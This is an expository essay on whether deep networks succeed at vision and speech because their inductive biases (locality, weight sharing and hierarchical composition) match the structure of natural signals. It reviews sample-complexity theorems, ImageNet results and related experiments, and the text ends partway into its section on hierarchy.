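# Do Deep Learning's Inductive Biases Explain Its Success at Vision and Speech?

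## What inductive bias is, and the argument to be tested

Deep learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns from examples by adjusting a stack of simple processing layers. Its first major successes were in recognising speech, from about 2009, and objects in photographs, from 2012. A popular explanation of these successes appeals to **inductive bias**, which is whatever makes a learning program choose one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. Photographs and recorded sounds have a particular structure: neighbouring values are related, the same pattern can appear anywhere, and large features consist of smaller ones. According to this **matching explanation**, deep networks do so well because they are biased towards such structure before they process any examples. Part of the explanation is almost undeniable, but people use it to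 mean quite different things, some much easier to defend than others.

### Several curves through the same points

The usual definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In 1980, as Gordon and desJardins quote in their 1995 survey, Mitchell called a bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from whether each one fits the examples.

Suppose a learner receives three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and has to predict y at x = 3. The straight line y = x passes through all three points and predicts 3. The curve y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) also passes through them for any number c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. It predicts 3 + 6c, which is 9 when c = 1 and can be any number with a suitable c. A program that copies the value of the nearest known point predicts 2. The three points alone give no reason to prefer any of these answers. A learner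 that answers 3 must therefore rely on something besides the data, perhaps a preference for simple polynomials, and this is its inductive bias.

A learner needs some inductive bias to generalise, because without any it could only repeat what it had memorised. The no-free-lunch theorem makes this point general. A bias helps to the degree that it matches the process behind the data. For example, a preference for straight lines helps if the points plot the position of a car moving at constant speed against time, but hurts if they plot the position of a falling stone.

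### How deep networks learn

In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described a deep network as layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A typical system in 2015 could have hundreds of millions of these adjustable weights.

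Training starts with an image and its correct label. The network turns the image into a score for each category, and an objective function measures how far the scores are from the right answer. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output layer backwards, then calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. Each weight is moved a little in the direction that lowers the error. Repeating this over many small batches of examples is called stochastic gradient descent. Researchers then measure accuracy on images kept out of training, because a network could score perfectly on the training images without learning anything useful.

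Layers can be connected in very different ways. In a **fully connected network (MLP)**, every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, so the design includes no assumption about which inputs are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph by the same rule, the task would be exactly as hard for an MLP as before, though a person could no longer recognise the images.

A **convolutional network (CNN)** slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights that covers a few neighbouring pixels, and the network applies the same grid at every position. LeCun and colleagues argued for **locality**, the assumption that nearby pixels should be combined before distant ones, because nearby pixel values tend to vary together and form recognisable motifs. They argued for **weight sharing**, the use of the same learned weights everywhere, because a motif that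 can appear in one part of an image can appear in any other. Most CNNs also contain pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that a slight shift of the motif makes little difference.

A **vision transformer (ViT)** cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other through an operation called attention. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) explain in *Deep Learning for AI* that the network compares a "query" vector from one place with "key" vectors from all the others, converts the matches into coefficients that sum to 1, and uses these to take a weighted average of "value" vectors. Attention ignores order, so designers add a code for each patch's position. A ViT still has some built-in assumptions about images, since each patch is a block of neighbouring pixels and all patches go through the same weights. But its architecture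 does not favour interactions between nearby patches over those between distant ones.

### Why memorising cannot work

The Stanford neuroscientist Russell Poldrack gives the fullest statement of the matching explanation in *The physics of representation* (2020). It begins with a photograph of a cat wearing a hat. The photograph measures 1434 by 1076 pixels, or 1,542,984 in all, and each pixel can take one of 256 levels of grey. One pixel therefore allows 256 possible images, two allow 65,536, and the whole photograph allows 256^1,542,984, a number with about 3.7 million digits. A machine that had produced one new image every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, a negligible fraction of the total.

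The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the **curse of dimensionality**. Each added dimension of the input multiplies the number of possible cases. A learner that worked as a lookup table, storing a label for each image, would need at least as many entries as there are possible images, while the networks that Poldrack discusses use only tens of millions of weights. The table also couldn't label new pictures. Turning Coco's photograph by three degrees and moving it down three pixels would make it a different entry, which nobody has filled in.

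Almost all of the images in that count would look like television static, and no camera will ever produce them. Poldrack argues that natural images occupy a tiny region of the space of possible images, and that a learner with the right assumptions about that region can learn from far fewer examples. Even that region contains vastly more pictures than anyone could collect and label.

So some bias is necessary, but the counting argument does not establish which one. A program that gives each new photograph the label of the most similar stored photograph also has a bias, and it can label any photograph. But it does badly, because similarity between raw pixels is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. LeCun and colleagues observe that two pictures of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, may differ greatly pixel by pixel if the pose and background differ, whereas pictures of a Samoyed and a wolf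 in the same position on similar backgrounds may be almost identical.

Poldrack notes that neural networks can approximate any continuous function under fairly mild conditions, but that nothing guarantees training will find a good approximation in reasonable time. MLPs and CNNs can both approximate such functions, so if the matching explanation is right, the difference between them must lie in which functions each tends to learn from a limited number of examples.

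### The success to be explained

The standard benchmark for object recognition is ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of held-out images for which the network's highest-scoring category matches the label. In 2012 a CNN now known as AlexNet almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods, and the field of computer vision soon adopted deep learning. AlexNet learned its own features, whereas earlier recognition systems, as LeCun and colleagues recount, relied on a hand-engineered "feature extractor" to convert raw pixels into a form that a simple classifier could use.

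*MAPS* (2026), a study that probes trained vision networks, lists accuracies for standard versions of AlexNet and many of its successors on the same validation images. *ViT-5* (2026) reports the accuracy of a transformer trained only on ImageNet, and *OmniVec* (2023) reports that of a system also trained on video, sound, text and three-dimensional data.

| Network | Kind | Training data | Top-1 accuracy | Source |
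|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | CNN | ImageNet-1k | 56.5% | *MAPS* |
| VGG-19 (2014) | CNN | ImageNet-1k | 72.4% | *MAPS* |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | CNN | ImageNet-1k | 76.1% | *MAPS* |
| ConvNeXt-Base (2022) | CNN | ImageNet-1k | 84.1% | *MAPS* |
| ViT-5-L (2026) | ViT | ImageNet-1k | 86.0% | *ViT-5* |
| OmniVec (2023) | Transformer | Images, video, sound, text and 3D data | 92.4% | *OmniVec* |

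Accuracy rose by nearly thirty points from AlexNet to ViT-5 without any additional training photographs. Model size does not explain all of the gain either, since ResNet-50 scores almost twenty points higher than AlexNet with 25.6 million weights to AlexNet's 61.1 million. Both are CNNs, so convolution itself cannot explain the gap between them. Depth, better training methods and more computation per image are likelier explanations. The best comparable CNN in the ViT-5 study reached 85.5%, half a point behind the transformer.

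Training on other data raises the score. OmniVec reached 92.4% in November 2023, improving on an earlier 91.1%. *Xray-Visual Models* (February 2026) reported 89.3% on linear probing, a harder variant of the test in which researchers freeze the trained network and fit only a simple classifier on top of it.

At accuracies this high, errors in the labels become a problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images fit more than one label, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. If that is right, a perfect observer would score no more than about 88% against the original labels, and a network that scores 92% must be reproducing some of the annotators' errors. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller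 and colleagues report that the best models already exceeded 95% on newer sets of labels. A difference of a point or so between the top models is therefore weak evidence of anything. The rise from 56.5% is too large for label errors to cast doubt on, and so is the even larger gain over the methods that came before AlexNet. Speech recognition improved comparably, as measured by word error rate.

### The argument in five premises

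Set out in full, the matching explanation runs as follows.

1. Learning from high-dimensional inputs requires an inductive bias, because no training set covers more than a sliver of the possible inputs.
2. Images and sounds have a particular structure: it is local, it repeats across positions, and it builds up from parts.
3. Deep networks favour functions with that structure.
4. This preference causes their success at perception.
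5. Where the structure is missing, the success should fade.

Poldrack argues for the first four, using the photograph of Coco to show why a bias is needed. Poldrack then relies on the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark and their colleague David Rolnick, who trace the structure of images to the laws of physics. Poldrack argues that a CNN's small filters exploit the locality of the physical world, and that the network's many layers exploit the way large structures arise from small ones. In Poldrack's view, recent success at recognising objects "reflects the degree to which" artificial networks, like brains, have biases that fit the world. The supporting evidence is that CNNs perform well and that activity inside them resembles activity in the visual cortex of monkeys.

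An early version of the argument appears in a 2015 review by LeCun and two colleagues, who wrote that "many natural signals are compositional hierarchies." In images, edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects. In speech, sounds build up through phonemes and syllables to words and sentences. This structure is called **hierarchical composition**. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the same three researchers attributed the strength of deep networks to "a particular form of compositionality" that works very well for perception.

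If deep learning succeeds because its biases match the structure of the data, it should succeed less where that structure is missing. This prediction follows from the argument, though it isn't something the argument's advocates set out to defend. *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) reports the expected pattern. It describes deep learning as most successful at perception and other tasks that people do without effort, and its use on tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps as "still in its infancy." But a year earlier, Poldrack had mentioned "similar progress" in language understanding and action planning. The 2015 review also described hierarchies in text as well as speech, and listed predicting the activity of drug molecules and analyzing particle accelerator data among deep learning's successes.

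If we decide that a field has the right structure only after seeing deep learning succeed there, premise 5 can never be proved wrong and has no content. To test it, we have to say beforehand what the structure is and measure it without looking at how well the networks do.

Premise 4, the causal claim, is open to a similar worry. Poldrack treats the performance of CNNs as evidence that their biases match the world, and the match as the reason for their performance. This inference to the best explanation is reasonable as long as no other explanation is about as good, but the explanation's own advocates offer one. *Deep Learning for AI* attributes the 2012 victory mainly to the work of Fei-Fei Li and collaborators in labelling more than a million images, and to Alex Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics processors. Apart from a few novelties, the network was of a kind that LeCun's group had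 been developing for many years. By the late 1990s a system built around a CNN was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States, but most computer-vision researchers took no interest. Because convolution was in use long before the breakthrough, it cannot explain why the breakthrough came in 2012. It may still explain why CNNs, rather than some other kind of learner, could benefit from the new data and hardware. To settle that, researchers have to intervene, either by removing the bias from the network and changing nothing else, or by removing the structure from the data.

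### Three readings of the explanation

The weakest form of the matching explanation, the **data-saving reading**, is that matching biases reduce the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy (the **sample complexity**). A network without the biases that learned just as much from the same number of images, over a range of training-set sizes, would be evidence against this reading. The reading could still be true if the two networks were equally accurate after a billion images, because the biases can save data on smaller training sets and stop mattering once data are plentiful.

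On the **necessity reading**, the success would not have occurred without biases built in for perception. A single network that lacks such biases and equals the best CNNs would refute this claim, but the claim has two versions. It could mean that nobody could have won the 2012 competition with an MLP, given about a million photographs and the hardware of the day. It could also mean that no amount of data and computation would ever make up for the missing biases. A network that caught up ten years later by training on hundreds of millions of images would refute only the second version.

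Poldrack argues that a system without structured representations "is destined to fail," but expressly allows that these representations may arise through experience as well as through evolution, so the argument does not require them to be built in. The curse of dimensionality rules out a learner with no bias at all, but not one that starts with a fairly general bias and picks up the specifically visual structure from its training images.

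The **contrast reading** is that matching biases explain why deep learning does better at perception than at symbolic reasoning. It would fail if deep networks became as good at algebra or logic as they are at photographs, because there would be no contrast left to explain. It would also fail if the contrast persisted but had another cause, such as the amount of training data available in each field. This reading depends on premise 5 in a way the other two do not, since someone can think that convolution reduces the data needed to learn from photographs without holding any view about algebra.

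These readings are easy to confuse, and evidence that inductive bias saves data is often used as evidence for the others. An experiment in which a CNN beats an MLP on a small set of photographs directly supports the data-saving reading. It provides little evidence about whether the MLP would catch up with more photographs, and none about logic.

### Where a bias can sit

So far the examples of bias have mostly come from a network's **architecture**, the way its units are connected. Architectural biases such as local filters and shared weights are the easiest to study because they are visible in the design. But Mitchell's definition covers any basis for preferring one generalisation over another, and a learner's bias can come from sources other than architecture.

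The **training procedure** is another source of inductive bias. Many settings of the weights may fit the training images equally well, and the one gradient descent finds depends on the starting weights, the step size and techniques such as dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training to stop the network from fitting quirks of the training examples. Two networks with identical wiring can therefore have different biases, and an MLP can still have a bias even though its wiring doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours.

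A bias can also enter through the **data**. The designers of AlexNet enlarged their training set with deformed copies of their photographs, a technique called **data augmentation**. A copy shifted a few pixels to the left and still labelled "cat" teaches the network that position does not matter. The designers made the copies on the assumption that a shifted cat is still a cat, and relative to the original photographs that assumption works exactly as a bias does. One might object that this is not strictly a bias in Mitchell's sense, because once the copies are in the training set, the network is only being consistent with its examples.

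Poldrack's own example shows how biases from the architecture and the training data mix. The brain and a good network both recognise Coco after a rotation of three degrees, and Poldrack counts this among the assumptions that defeat the curse of dimensionality. Sliding a filter across an image handles shifts but not rotations. An ordinary CNN has to learn about rotations from its training images, either from cats that happened to be tilted or from copies that an engineer tilted. This matters a great deal for the necessity reading, because a researcher who replaces the CNN with an MLP but still shifts and flips the training images has removed a bias from the architecture and left a similar one in the data.

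## Locality and weight sharing: what convolution assumes and how much data it saves

Locality sets most entries of a convolutional layer's weight matrix to zero, and weight sharing makes the remaining entries repeat. Because the two assumptions are separate, a theorist can drop one, keep the other, and work out how many more examples the network needs.

### Convolution as a matrix

The weighted sums in a layer amount to multiplying its input by a matrix. Suppose the input is a row of six pixels and the layer produces four output values. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, 24 in all. A convolutional layer that slides a filter with weights a, b and c along the row has this matrix instead:

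```
a  b  c  0  0  0
0  a  b  c  0  0
0  0  a  b  c  0
0  0  0  a  b  c
```

Each row of the matrix produces one output. The zeros express locality, since each output depends on only three neighbouring pixels. The repetition of a, b and c expresses weight sharing, so training can adjust only three numbers. A **locally connected network (LCN)** keeps the zeros but drops the repetition, so each of the four rows has its own three weights and the layer has twelve. Engineers seldom use LCNs, but theorists find them useful because an LCN differs from a CNN only in weight sharing and from an MLP only in locality.

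With the filter (1, 2, 3) and the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), a single bright pixel on a dark background, the output is (3, 2, 1, 0). If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the output becomes (0, 3, 2, 1), which is the same pattern shifted by one place. This property, where shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, is called **equivariance**. If a later layer adds up the four outputs, it gets 6 both times. This is **invariance**, where shifting the input leaves the result unchanged. An LCN guarantees neither property, because it applies different weights to the pixel in its new position. Even in the CNN, both properties fail at the edges. Moving the pixel one more place to the right gives (0, 0, 3, 2), which loses the final 1 of the pattern.

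The savings are much larger at a realistic size. For example, a layer might apply 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, so the image has 3,072 inputs and each filter has 27 weights. Padding the borders lets each filter produce a full 32 by 32 grid, which gives the layer 65,536 outputs. The weight counts below leave out the constant that each unit adds to its sum.

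| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 64 × 27 | 1,728 |
| Locally connected | 65,536 × 27 | 1,769,472 |
| Fully connected | 65,536 × 3,072 | 201,326,592 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and weight sharing divides it by another 1,024, the number of positions in the image.

### Why counting weights is not enough

How many examples a network needs depends on more than its number of weights. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained CNNs and MLPs of several widths and depths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and plotted accuracy against the number of weights. The CNNs were more accurate regardless of the number of weights, so shrinking an MLP does not make it match a CNN.

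A wide enough MLP could imitate any CNN by setting the unneeded weights to zero and repeating the others at every position. Even so, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that an MLP trained by standard methods can need far more examples than a CNN.

The argument starts from a stronger version of the fact that scrambling the pixels makes no difference to an MLP. An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and one rotation of that space can be applied to every training and test image. Each new "pixel" is then a mixture of all the old ones, so this is different from turning the picture. An MLP that starts from random Gaussian weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent performs exactly as well on the rotated images as on the originals. It can therefore learn a task from few examples only if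 it could learn each of the task's many rotated versions from equally few. A CNN does not have this limitation, because the rotation destroys the neighbourhoods on which its filters depend.

A toy task shows how weight sharing can save data. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. The MLP's prediction for a new input can depend only on that input's inner products with the training inputs, and these are zero when the non-zero entries are in different positions. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the new inputs have their non-zero entry in a position where no training input had one. The MLP's predictions for those inputs are no better than chance, so its expected error is at least a quarter. Weight sharing avoids this problem because whatever a filter learns at one position applies at all the others.

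The gap is larger in the main theorem, where the inputs are independent Gaussian noise and the label records whether the squares of the first half of the values add up to more than the squares of the second half. An MLP needs a number of examples that grows as d², where d is the number of input values, while a two-layer CNN needs a fixed number however large d is. For a 32 by 32 colour image, d² is about nine million, though the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. This proves that the gap can exist, but the task is not much like vision, because the inputs have no structure and the label depends equally on every value. Li and colleagues also tested a similar label on real CIFAR-10 photographs, based on whether the first colour channel was stronger overall than the second, and the CNNs again needed far less data.

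Another of their tasks is closer to recognising a texture. Each image is a row of d pixels, all black except two white ones, and the learner has to tell whether the white pixels touch or have one black pixel between them. The theorem for this task covers popular training methods such as Adam. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the argument about rotations doesn't apply to it, but the argument about scrambling does. An MLP needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter, or at least 100 for a row of 1,000 pixels. A CNN that perfectly fits nine training examples has a 99% chance of making no errors at all, however long the row is.

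### What locality saves

Locality and weight sharing both help on the texture task, because the pair of white pixels could appear anywhere in the row. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz isolated locality by fixing the position. Their inputs are strings of n bits, and the label depends on k consecutive bits at one fixed but unknown position, where k is roughly log n. They proved that a CNN can learn any such rule by gradient descent in time polynomial in n. An LCN can too, and weight sharing gives no benefit because the pattern matters in only one place.

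An MLP trained by gradient descent gets stuck unless it is impractically large. The proof uses inputs of n uniformly random bits and a label that records whether the number of −1s among k of those bits is odd or even. With n = 100 and k = 7, about 16 billion sets of seven bits could determine the label, and random starting weights don't bias the MLP towards any of them. The gradient at the start of training is therefore almost zero, which is too small to guide the weights towards a solution.

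This is the closest theory comes to supporting the necessity reading, because more examples would not help the MLP. But the proof assumes that the bits are independent, so the theorem does not cover photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. An MLP might use these correlations to learn which pixels belong together.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also tested whether local networks do better because their architecture fits the task. They put handwritten digits in a row and made the label depend on whether the three middle digits gave an odd or even result. Each filter in the CNN and the LCN was exactly wide enough for three digits. Both networks did well however long the row was, while the MLP fell to chance at 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the MLP did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did badly on long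 ones. Only the distance between the relevant digits had changed, so the local networks' advantage in the first experiment came from the fit between their architecture and the task.

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, asked how quickly error falls as the training set grows. If the error after n examples is proportional to n^(−β), halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as many examples. For a learner that assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs, β is about 1/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so halving the error would take about 2^3,072 times as much data. This is another form of the curse of dimensionality. Favero and colleagues cite measured exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for the best networks on ImageNet, so halving their error takes between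 four and ten times as much data.

In this model, the correct answer is a sum of contributions, each of which depends on one small patch of the input. If the learner's filters cover s values and are at least as large as the relevant patches, β = α/s, where α measures how smooth the contributions are. With α = 1 and filters that cover nine values, halving the error takes 2^9 = 512 times as many examples, whether the image has a thousand pixels or a million. Filters larger than necessary make learning slower, and once they cover the whole image, the curse of dimensionality returns. If the filters are too small, some error remains however much data the learner has.

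Dropping weight sharing leaves the exponent unchanged but multiplies the number of examples needed by the number of patches. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality, rather than translation invariance, overcomes the curse of dimensionality. Their conclusion is right about the exponent, but a constant factor can still determine whether training is practical. If the factor were 1,024, as it would be for a filter applied at every pixel of a 32 by 32 image, a locally connected network (LCN) would need over a billion photographs to match a CNN trained on 1.2 million.

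Favero and colleagues obtained this result for kernel regression, which describes extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. They assumed that inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, which is not true of photographs, and they derived the exponent using heuristic methods from statistical physics. Their numerical tests agreed with the formula even when the data violated some of these assumptions, and smaller filters also made the error fall faster on CIFAR-10. The 2021 model leaves out depth, since it adds up its patches without combining small parts into larger ones. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), Favero's doctoral thesis, extends the analysis to deeper networks, which can adapt to the scale of the local patterns.

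### What weight sharing saves

In realistic images of an object, a pattern appears in different places against an uninformative background. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) built a task with these features in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. Each input consists of k patches with d values each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, and the others contain only noise. The learner has to tell whether the input contains the pattern or its negative.

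For a given level of noise and an input of k patches with d values each, the CNN needs on the order of k + d examples, the LCN at least k·d and the MLP at least k²·d. With 64 patches of 16 values, these come to 80, 1,024 and 65,536, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The LCN and MLP both need a factor of k because they must learn the pattern separately in each patch. The MLP needs another factor of k because it must also learn which inputs form a patch. The CNN uses the same weights for every patch, so it learns the pattern from all of them together. The lower bounds apply to every training method that has the same symmetries as gradient descent, so better tuning would not close the gap.

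The data in this theorem fit a CNN almost perfectly. The pattern never straddles two patches, the CNN is given the patch boundaries, and the pattern is always the same apart from its sign and added noise. In real images, a cat's pose varies and the cat is sometimes partly hidden. The theorem therefore shows how much a CNN gains if images have the assumed structure. Other evidence is needed to test the second premise of the matching explanation, that real images do have this structure.

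### Following the whole course of training

Most of these results are bounds, or rates that hold up to an unknown constant. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (October 2026), Mori and Weber calculated how the error changes throughout training. They used a **teacher-student** set-up, in which a fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's labels. Because the researchers choose the teacher, they know exactly what the student should learn.

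Each input has P positions arranged in a ring, with D features at each. This resembles the input to a later layer of a CNN, which has many features at each of a modest number of positions. The features are Gaussian, and the same feature at any two positions has correlation c. The teacher is a small CNN that applies a single filter at every position, passes each result through an S-shaped function and adds up the outputs. One student is a CNN, and the other is an LCN with filters of the same size but P times as many weights. Each training step uses a fresh example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. When D is very large, a small set of differential equations describes the students' progress exactly, and simulations with D = 1,000 already agree with them.

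If the positions are uncorrelated (c = 0), weight sharing makes learning exactly P times faster. The CNN's one filter receives a correction from each of the P positions in an example, while each of the LCN's filters receives one only from its own position. With four positions, the LCN therefore needs four times as many examples as the CNN to reach any given error.

To study locality, Mori and Weber gave the CNN student a filter larger than the teacher's. The student needs on the order of D examples when its filter is the right size, and on the order of D log D when the filter is too large. They found the D log D result by solving the equations numerically, not by proof. A filter that is too large can contain the teacher's filter at several offsets, each of which gives an equally good solution. Early in training, the student's filter overlaps with several of these solutions at once, and the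 error stops falling until small random asymmetries in the starting weights tip the filter towards one of them. These asymmetries start at about 1/√D and grow exponentially, so the length of this plateau is proportional to log D.

A logarithmic penalty is mild, since log D only doubles when D grows from a thousand to a million. In the model of Favero and colleagues, by contrast, an oversized filter worsens the exponent. The two results are compatible because the models differ. Mori and Weber's teacher computes a very simple function of each patch, their number of positions stays fixed as D grows, and their student can learn to ignore the parts of its filter it does not need. The kernel methods of Favero and colleagues cannot learn to ignore unneeded inputs, so each one worsens the exponent. How much data locality saves therefore depends on how complicated the local patterns are and on whether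 the network can learn which inputs matter.

### When the positions are correlated

Real images are strongly correlated across space. A patch of sky usually has more sky next to it, so the second patch adds less information than a new photograph would. When Mori and Weber set c above zero, the exact P-fold advantage disappeared. In their example with four positions and c = 0.5, the LCN learned faster than the CNN when both used the same learning rate.

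The LCN also ended up with a lower error when the labels contained noise. With a small fixed learning rate, training never settles completely, because each noisy label pushes the weights slightly off course. For the CNN, the error that remains is approximately

(ησ²/π) · [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)]

where η is the learning rate, σ the amount of noise in the labels and T the scale of the teacher's weights. For the LCN only the first term in the square brackets remains. With six positions, T = 1 and c = 0.5, the CNN's remaining error is about 3.2 times the LCN's. The CNN uses the same slightly wrong filter everywhere, so on correlated inputs it makes similar mistakes at every position, and they add up. The LCN's filters are wrong in unrelated ways, and their mistakes partly cancel.

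The network with the correct assumption does worse here, which seems to count against the matching explanation, but the comparison is not entirely fair because both networks used the same learning rate. Mori and Weber then chose the best constant learning rate for each student and each length of training. The LCN still did better when training was short or the correlation strong, but the CNN did better when training was long. The CNN's best learning rate was lower than the LCN's, which more than made up for its greater sensitivity to noise.

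This is not a prediction about photographs. In the model, every pair of positions is equally correlated, whereas in an image the correlation fades with distance. The inputs are Gaussian and contain no objects or edges, and the student sees each example only once. The model does show that the number of positions is a poor estimate of how much data weight sharing saves on real images. Weight sharing can still be understood as saving data, but the amount depends on the correlations in the data, the noise in the labels and the length of training.

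### A preference for photographs before any training

The theorems start from artificial data that have the assumed structure. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) used real pictures and fitted a separate CNN to each one. The network, with about two million weights, turned a fixed block of random numbers into an image. Its weights started at random values and were adjusted by gradient descent until the output reproduced the target picture.

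"Deep Image Prior" trained a CNN to reproduce each of four targets: a natural photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels randomly scrambled, and pure noise. The network could eventually reproduce nearly any of them, but it reproduced the photograph much faster than the scrambled version or the pure noise. The scrambled version contains exactly the same pixel values as the photograph, so the network must favour how a photograph arranges its pixels. It cannot have learned this from other photographs, because it was trained only on the target image. This is direct evidence for the third premise, that deep networks favour functions with the structure of natural signals, at least for CNNs that generate images.

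The preference is strong enough to help remove noise from photographs. A network fitted to a noisy photograph reproduces the scene before the noise, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture. On a standard set of nine noisy colour images, Ulyanov and colleagues' network scored up to 31.00 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. Two popular methods designed by hand scored 31.42 and 30.26. In enlarging small pictures fourfold, the untrained network scored 29.90 on one test set, against 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on many images. By this measure, the architecture alone achieved about 40% of the trained network's improvement over interpolation.

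It is less clear which part of the architecture is responsible. Ulyanov and colleagues found that deeper versions filled in missing regions better and that skip connections, which carry information past some layers, could seriously harm the results. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) studied a much simpler generator, the deep decoder, which has no trainable filters wider than one pixel. It too fits a natural image much faster than noise, so trainable spatial filters cannot be essential. The preference more likely comes from the fixed steps that enlarge the image by blending neighbouring values, which is still a form of locality.

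The review *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) reports that untrained networks can improve on older methods for accelerated magnetic resonance imaging, but that the precise reason is difficult to pinpoint. It adds that researchers usually still need data to choose settings such as the learning rate. Restoring an image is also a different task from recognising what it shows. A bias toward smooth surfaces and clean edges gives a network some of what it needs to recognise a cat, but the network must still learn what cats look like.

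### Real CNNs are not shift-invariant

Real CNNs can depart from this idealised description. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested widely used ImageNet networks on images shifted by a single pixel. When they shrank each image and shifted it within a black frame, some networks changed their top prediction almost 30% of the time, though no person could see the difference. The black frames were unlike the training images, which may have exaggerated the effect, but even with ordinary crops three of the networks changed their top prediction 6 to 7% of the time.

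Subsampling breaks the shift equivariance of convolution. To save computation, most CNNs keep only every second output of some layers. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example. Take the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and keep the larger value of each successive pair. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one place and wraps round at the end, every pair contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the pattern is lost. A network that halves its grid several times is exactly equivariant only to shifts by a multiple of the total reduction. Azulay and Weiss put that reduction at 60 in each direction for one network they tested, which makes it exactly equivariant to only one shift in 3,600.

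Data augmentation only partly fixes this. Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained on randomly cropped and resized images became invariant only for images that closely resembled the training set. A CNN that does no subsampling and sums its final features over all positions would be exactly invariant, apart from border effects, even for images unlike any it had seen.

Zhang proposed a remedy that takes less computation: blur each layer's output slightly before discarding values. In the example above, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer together, though still different. On ImageNet, blurring made a standard 50-layer network up to 2.1 percentage points more likely to give two shifted copies of an image the same label, and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieved perfect invariance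 to whole-pixel shifts, for images that wrap round at the edges, by using the image's content to choose which values to keep. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extended invariance to shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

The objection is correct about invariance, but it is weaker against the claim that convolution saves data. Subsampling leaves the weights shared, so each filter still learns from many positions in every image, which is the source of the saving in the theorems. Zhang's experiment also somewhat supports the matching explanation, because bringing a network closer to the assumed symmetry made it more accurate. But the gain was less than one point, while accuracy on ImageNet has risen by nearly thirty points since AlexNet. Exact shift invariance can have contributed very little to that rise, because most of it came from networks that were not exactly shift invariant.

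## Hierarchy: why depth helps when signals are built from parts

Locality and weight sharing help a network find small patterns, such as an edge or a patch of fur. To recognise a cat, which may fill the whole photograph, the network must also combine those patterns. According to the matching explanation, many layers help with this because images have hierarchical composition, with small parts forming larger ones. This explains deep learning's success only if photographs contain such a hierarchy, a deep network can represent it, and training finds it from a feasible number of examples.

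### Why physics might favour simple functions

Poldrack relies on a physical argument that Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick made in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016). They ask how networks of modest size can classify images when so many images are possible, and answer that the laws of physics generate only a tiny and unusually simple class of data.

One of their examples is a microphone that records the air pressure at successive moments, say 1,000 of them. The negative logarithm of a recording's probability, which physicists call the Hamiltonian, could in principle contain products of any number of pressures. But Hamiltonians in physics seldom multiply more than four quantities together. If this one multiplies at most two, it has 501,500 coefficients, apart from a constant. If each pressure interacts only with the ones just before and after it, 2,999 remain. If the coefficients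 are also the same at every moment, only three remain. These reductions come from low-order interactions, locality and symmetry, and convolution assumes the last two.

Hierarchy comes from the way data are generated. In a simple example, the choice between "cat" and "dog" determines the animal's colouring, shape and posture. These determine a two-dimensional picture, which is then given a random size, position and background. Each step depends only on the result of the one before. Lin and colleagues proved that an ideal classifier can undo such a chain one step at a time while keeping all the information the image still contains about the category. The classifier is then a composition of simpler functions, and a deep network can devote a few layers to each.

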